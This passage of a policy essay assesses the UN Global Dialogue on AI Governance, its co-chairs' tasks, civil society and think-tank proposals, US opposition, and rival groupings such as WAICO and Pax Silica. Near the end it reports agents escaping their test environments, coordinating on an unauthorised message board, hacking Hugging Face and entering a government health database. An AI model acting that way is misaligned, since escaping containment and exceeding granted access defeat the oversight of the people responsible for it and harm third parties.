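Williams, from Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Cha, from South Korea, have 199 days between their appointment and the opening of the New York session on 3 May 2027. Tammsaar said the Geneva team had worked for 249 days. The new co-chairs have about seven weeks less and a harder job, since they must also lead the consultations on "common understandings" for the review of the Global Digital Compact. In mid-November, they were still working on a roadmap, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

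The Center recommends using the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations and the session's design. The Panel has begun to publish thematic briefs, which could give governments something more specific to discuss than a general report. In Geneva, Finlay passed on a related suggestion to align the Panel's seven working groups with the Dialogue's four clusters, so that each discussion starts with relevant evidence. This would cost little money. In September, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists.

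Civil society groups want broader consultation before the New York session. In the read-out that CADE describes, they encourage the co-chairs and the Secretariat to attend the Internet Governance Forum, which Kenya was due to host in 2026. Some of the Africans who could not get to Geneva would find a meeting in Nairobi easier to reach. The New York session may be no more accessible than Geneva was, since many participants will need American visas. It will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, so some delegates can attend both on one trip.

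Costa Rica's proposal is the most ready to become a workstream because it already has a defined scope and a date. Williams and Cha could ask a few governments and independent experts to draft a common incident form before May, then test it on real cases from several countries. If officials in Nairobi and Seoul filled it in differently for the same chatbot failure, the drafters would know which definitions to fix.

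## How was the essay received, and what do sceptics say?

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Bąk and colleagues. Web searches for the essay's title, and for its three authors together, found no article that answers, cites or republishes it. They found only a "Related" link beneath another Tech Policy Press article, published a day after the essay. Most opinion pieces get no reply, and diplomats seldom reveal what they have read, so the lack of replies is weak evidence about the essay's influence and no evidence about its quality.

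The main idea was popular, though. Several people asked for working institutions in the months around the Geneva session, but most wanted something slightly different from what the essay proposes.

### Other calls for institutions

In January, Camelli and de Mooij had already proposed a Roadmap instead of another declaration. Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that works on technology and society, made a similar case in her World Economic Forum article before the Geneva session. She wanted people to judge the Dialogue by the durable mechanisms it left behind, not by "the strength of its final declaration". The Dialogue was never going to adopt a declaration, so her contrast has the same flaw as the essay's title.

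Knight also worries that governments and charitable funders make large bets based on information from the AI companies they are trying to govern. She thinks philanthropy could support independent evaluators, training and coordination, which fit neither market incentives nor government mandates very well. Her proposal partly fills a gap in the essay, which names no source of money. But a foundation can change its priorities after a few years, and Knight has an interest in the proposal because she runs one.

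The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, an article written in Geneva in July, comes closest to the essay's thesis. It argues that guidance on AI is outpacing implementation and that nobody has settled who is responsible for making trust in AI work in practice. It proposes a federated network of the AI safety, security and trust institutes that many countries are setting up. Each institute would keep its own priorities, but they would share testing methods, report incidents in the same way, and track which countries can carry out which tasks.

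The essay calls for the Dialogue to create a new standing mechanism, while the Atlantic Council wants existing organisations to work together better and warns against "yet another collection of disconnected institutions". Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE described a similar gap to Tech Policy Press: "The fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't", referring to software that lets separate systems work together. A UN workstream could connect these organisations if it had a narrow task, such as a common incident form, but with a broad task it could easily become another disconnected institution.

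The Atlantic Council's model is the internet, which runs on shared standards and has no central authority. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a computer must follow the internet's basic standards to connect, whereas an AI company can ignore a shared safety test and still sell its product. Governments would have to create an incentive to comply, for example by refusing to buy systems that have not passed the test.

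### What five civil society coalitions asked for

The most detailed requests came on 31 July in a joint read-out report by five civil society coalitions, published by Global Network Initiative. The coalitions wanted the Dialogue to "mandate and resource" a working group on content authenticity and information integrity before the New York session. The group would have specific deliverables and civil society at its centre. This proposal is very close to the essay's idea of a workstream and has the advantage of a defined subject, but it also lacks a legal mandate.

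Such a group would have to make trade-offs. One way to fight deepfakes is to attach a record of origin to a photo or video, so viewers can check who made it and whether anyone has edited it. But the same record could identify a dissident who filmed the police. The coalitions want these systems to put privacy before surveillance and to have independent checks.

The coalitions also mention the Universal Periodic Review of human rights, which Bąk and colleagues see as possible inspiration for a new procedure. The coalitions want governments to use the existing review to account for their AI policies, and they ask the co-chairs and the UN Secretariat to stress that it needs enough money to monitor AI-related harms. This approach is cheaper and quicker than creating a new procedure, though it would do little about frontier models.

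The coalitions go further than the essay in several places. They want the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding standards of public accountability. They also want any AI system in medicine, the courts or social protection to meet minimum performance levels for different groups. In Marenia, the invented country from earlier, the welfare ministry's system wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of households that spoke the smaller language. A rule capping wrongful flags at 1 per cent in every language group would have blocked the system before it stopped anyone's benefits.

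The coalitions also raise a problem that the essay leaves out. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, so they barely appear in the data companies use to train AI. Connecting them will not fix this by itself. Developers increasingly train models on the output of earlier models, which could make the gaps permanent. The coalitions therefore want countries to collect data about these people soon, with their consent.

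Catastrophic risk gets much less attention than in the essay. It comes up mainly among the red lines the coalitions proposed, and they do not ask for a standing process on it.

### Is more access to AI a good aim?

Aneja and Gupta, of Digital Futures Lab, agree with the essay that evidence from affected communities needs a formal route into the Dialogue. They are more doubtful about capacity-building. They think the UN assumes that access to AI is good in itself and that limited access is mainly a deficit to overcome. In their view, this overlooks who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether AI helps development at all.

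Their objection applies more to the UN's programmes than to the essay, because most of the capacity that Bąk and colleagues want is for overseeing AI. A well-trained regulator may conclude that a ministry should not buy a system. But the essay also calls for AI tools to be "public goods" and does not discuss when a country would be better off without them.

Aneja and Gupta also complain that neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel paid enough attention to which companies and governments cause the harms they discussed. Whether it identifies those responsible would be a useful test for any workstream. A report that names the ministry, the supplier and the contract term makes it clear who needs to act, unlike a general finding that "AI systems discriminate".

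In *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) praise the Dialogue's inclusiveness and attention to human rights but find a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose. They also find it unclear how the Dialogue relates to other meetings, such as the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. They lead MAP-AI, one of the five coalitions, and propose eight policy areas as a starting point.

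Some of their suggestions are specific. Companies could use a standard template to report security incidents, malfunctions and misuse to governments. Severity ratings could account for a country's resources, since a system failure that one hospital can handle may kill people in another. Governments could decide in advance when they may order a company to pause or withdraw an AI system, and who would check that power. But Hickok and colleagues cover eight areas, which is more than the Dialogue could handle at once, and do not choose among them.

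The agreement among these groups is a little less impressive than it looks, because Global Network Initiative published the read-out report and both of the other articles, and it runs MAP-AI with a research centre in Delhi. Knight and the Atlantic Council are better evidence that the idea had spread beyond one network.

### Does geopolitics matter more than the agenda?

Komaitis (2026) measures success very differently in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, the article that contained the link to the essay. He argues that rivalry between states matters more than anything on the programme, and he names three temptations: to avoid talking about security, to talk only about security, and to treat developing countries as prizes for the great powers to win.

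Governments had partly given in to the first temptation before they arrived, because the founding resolution excludes military AI. Komaitis's third point supports the essay. He writes that many developing countries want to know where their computing power will come from and how AI models will learn their languages, and are not choosing between an American and a Chinese model.

Komaitis would count the Geneva session as a success if governments remained willing to talk to each other. He cites the first meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, which produced no grand agreement but showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other. The Dialogue did well by that standard, since even the United States took part, but it did badly by the essay's standard because it ended without workstreams.

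The comparison with 1985 also shows the limits of talking. Reagan and Gorbachev controlled the weapons they were discussing, but most of the governments in Geneva control no frontier models, and the United States took part only "at the working level", according to Brookings. Talks are less likely to lead to a later agreement when the participants cannot make the key decisions. Such talks can still help governments coordinate their own policies, which is a good reason to want something more practical than talk.

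The three scholars who analysed governments' statements for EJIL: Talk! found a different obstacle. They argue that an inclusive forum needs at least some shared understanding of the problem, and that human rights do not provide it. Neither the Group of 77 and China nor a separate group of governments that promotes AI capacity-building mentioned human rights.

This is awkward for Bąk and colleagues, who hope the Dialogue can align AI governance around dignity, rights and other "shared values". They write on behalf of the Global Majority, but the largest bloc of Global Majority governments left those values out of its statement. The scholars found common ground on access to AI and the ability to govern it, so governments are more likely to cooperate on the essay's second demand than on its third. But Aneja and Gupta distrust the aim of access, so an agreement among governments could still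 disappoint many of the people it is supposed to help.

Others doubt that the UN can do much. Chatham House thought in 2025 that the new bodies could help set the agenda and produce non-binding norms, which can still be powerful. But it warned that they could not enforce anything and might not keep pace with the technology. It also judged traditional international institutions increasingly ill-suited to an unpredictable crisis in nuclear or biological security. A yearly meeting is the wrong tool for an emergency, although governments could use it to agree in advance whom to call.

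Experts at a private Brookings meeting on 23 July gave the Geneva session mixed but broadly constructive reviews. More than one called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. But they doubted that the General Assembly in September would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues, such as responding to incidents involving models with downloadable weights and reporting the risks AI poses to the financial system. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

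### What does the United States object to?

American opposition to a UN role in AI predates the Geneva session. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States stated its position at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the fullest explanation at India's AI summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. The speech, which the White House published as Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, criticises the Dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". Kratsios made three main arguments:

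1. **Local needs.** AI governance should serve particular people, so their own governments should do it.
2. **Freedom.** Central control in the name of safety could make it easier to use AI for tyranny.
3. **Competition.** A focus on speculative risks protects large companies from competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

Central control is a real danger, but the Dialogue cannot license a model, fine a company or overrule a national law, so the objection applies more to what it might become. Countries that depend on American models have little local control, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026.

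Kratsios, like the essay, said that developing countries lack money and technical skill. His answer was to help them buy and use American AI, through development banks, a World Bank fund and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps. This might help a hospital install a chatbot much sooner than a UN programme would. But a country that gets both its AI and its advisers from the same supplier still needs somebody who can check the product.

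The American position leaves room for some cooperation. In early June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he was open to coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, though the administration had not yet decided how to do so.

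### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

Oweke warned before the Geneva session that if the UN failed, AI governance would remain with exclusive clubs while incompatible national policies spread. Two such groups grew quickly in the summer of 2026, one led by China and one by the United States.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue's Geneva session ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The founders include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 36.

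WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It is independent of the UN, but the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Guterres attended the signing.

The experts at Brookings noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they saw more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo have since signed, which slightly weakens the point about Africa but not the one about commitments. The experts added that China had so far built more capacity in other countries by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

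Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, Germany, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg rejected a global framework at the summit and offered "innovation sovereignty" instead. By this he meant a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than building every part of the technology itself.

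Pax Silica has some money, which the Dialogue lacks. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. The first plan is for a digital platform that would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by recording where they come from. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it. But several of the Brookings experts questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public framework or roadmap.

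| | UN Dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | Two ambassadors, who change each year | China | United States |
| Who belongs | Open to all 193 UN members | At least 36 signatories by 31 July 2026 | 24 signatories by August 2026 |
| Basis | General Assembly resolution | Agreement between governments | Non-binding declaration |
| Main purpose | Discussion of AI governance | Cooperation on AI and its governance | Secure supply chains |
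| Main weakness | No power to make rules | Few clear commitments | No public roadmap |

Both groupings do badly on the essay's test of who helped to design them, because a great power proposed each one and invited others to join. The Brookings experts feared that the groupings together would make AI governance look like a contest between two camps.

However, smaller countries have not always picked a side. Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June, less than two weeks before they took leading roles in Geneva. For these governments, the UN is one forum among several. This makes the Dialogue more useful as a link between groups, but it also means these governments can turn to other forums if the Dialogue achieves nothing.

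### Did September prove the sceptics right?

World leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Many governments wanted the UN to do more. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits of AI. Pakistan supported slowing the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Bąk and colleagues share this concern about rules that a few countries write for everyone.

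On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted common testing standards. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe", which suggests that concern about catastrophic risk extends beyond rich countries.

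Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the positions of other leaders, including China's Xi Jinping.

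The Council gave catastrophic risk more prominence than the Geneva session had, but it is a poor fit for the essay's fourth demand. It has only 15 members, so most Global Majority countries have no seat at any given time, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its resolutions. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can make binding decisions, but China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, can each block them.

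The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. This shows that the two powers can agree despite their rivalry, and it supports the Brookings experts' view that progress depends on their agreeing about a particular problem. But the deal is separate from the UN's universal processes, so other governments will have to find out whether they benefit from it.

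### What can other countries build without the AI powers?

The main objection to the essay is that institutions cannot bind the leading AI powers if those powers stay out. This is true, but joining would not bind them either, because the Dialogue's mandate creates no binding obligations. It is more useful to compare what other countries can do together with what each can do alone.

Two incidents show the difference. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the case in a September brief. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

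A UN workstream without American support could not have inspected OpenAI's testing environment, so it could not have prevented either incident. But Australia could have used the workstream to send other health ministries a description of how the agent got in, without needing agreement from OpenAI or Washington. With that description, even Marenia's data protection inspectors, who cannot test an AI model, could have asked the health ministry to search its records for the same pattern.

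Companies can also be easier to influence than their home governments. If thirty countries put the same audit terms in their public contracts, a supplier may find it cheaper to accept them than to lose all thirty customers. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for incident warnings, purchasing and training, but weak for dangers that arise inside a laboratory before a model's release.

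A more troubling version of the objection is that an absent power can discourage others from taking part. Aneja and Gupta note that American policies often shape the behaviour of smaller countries and close allies. Members of Pax Silica that worry about losing access to American models may not want to lead a workstream the United States dislikes. Costa Rica is a mildly encouraging example, since it proposed common AI standards in Geneva soon after joining Pax Silica. But a proposal is less provocative than an institution that investigates American companies.

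Focusing on deepfakes could make cooperation easier, because they were on Helberg's list in June and are also central to the working group that the civil society coalitions want. A workstream on them would be useful without the United States and would leave room for it to join. But Helberg was talking about coordination with other countries in general, not through the UN, and Kratsios's speech in September suggests little interest in anything resembling a UN structure.

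Marenia could ask American companies for incident reports without the US federal government's permission. According to Brookings, California's AI law, SB 53, includes provisions on public incident reporting, and the state has coordinated its definition of an incident with New York. If other governments used compatible definitions, an American company could send Marenia much the same report that it prepares for California, and would have less reason to complain about the cost.
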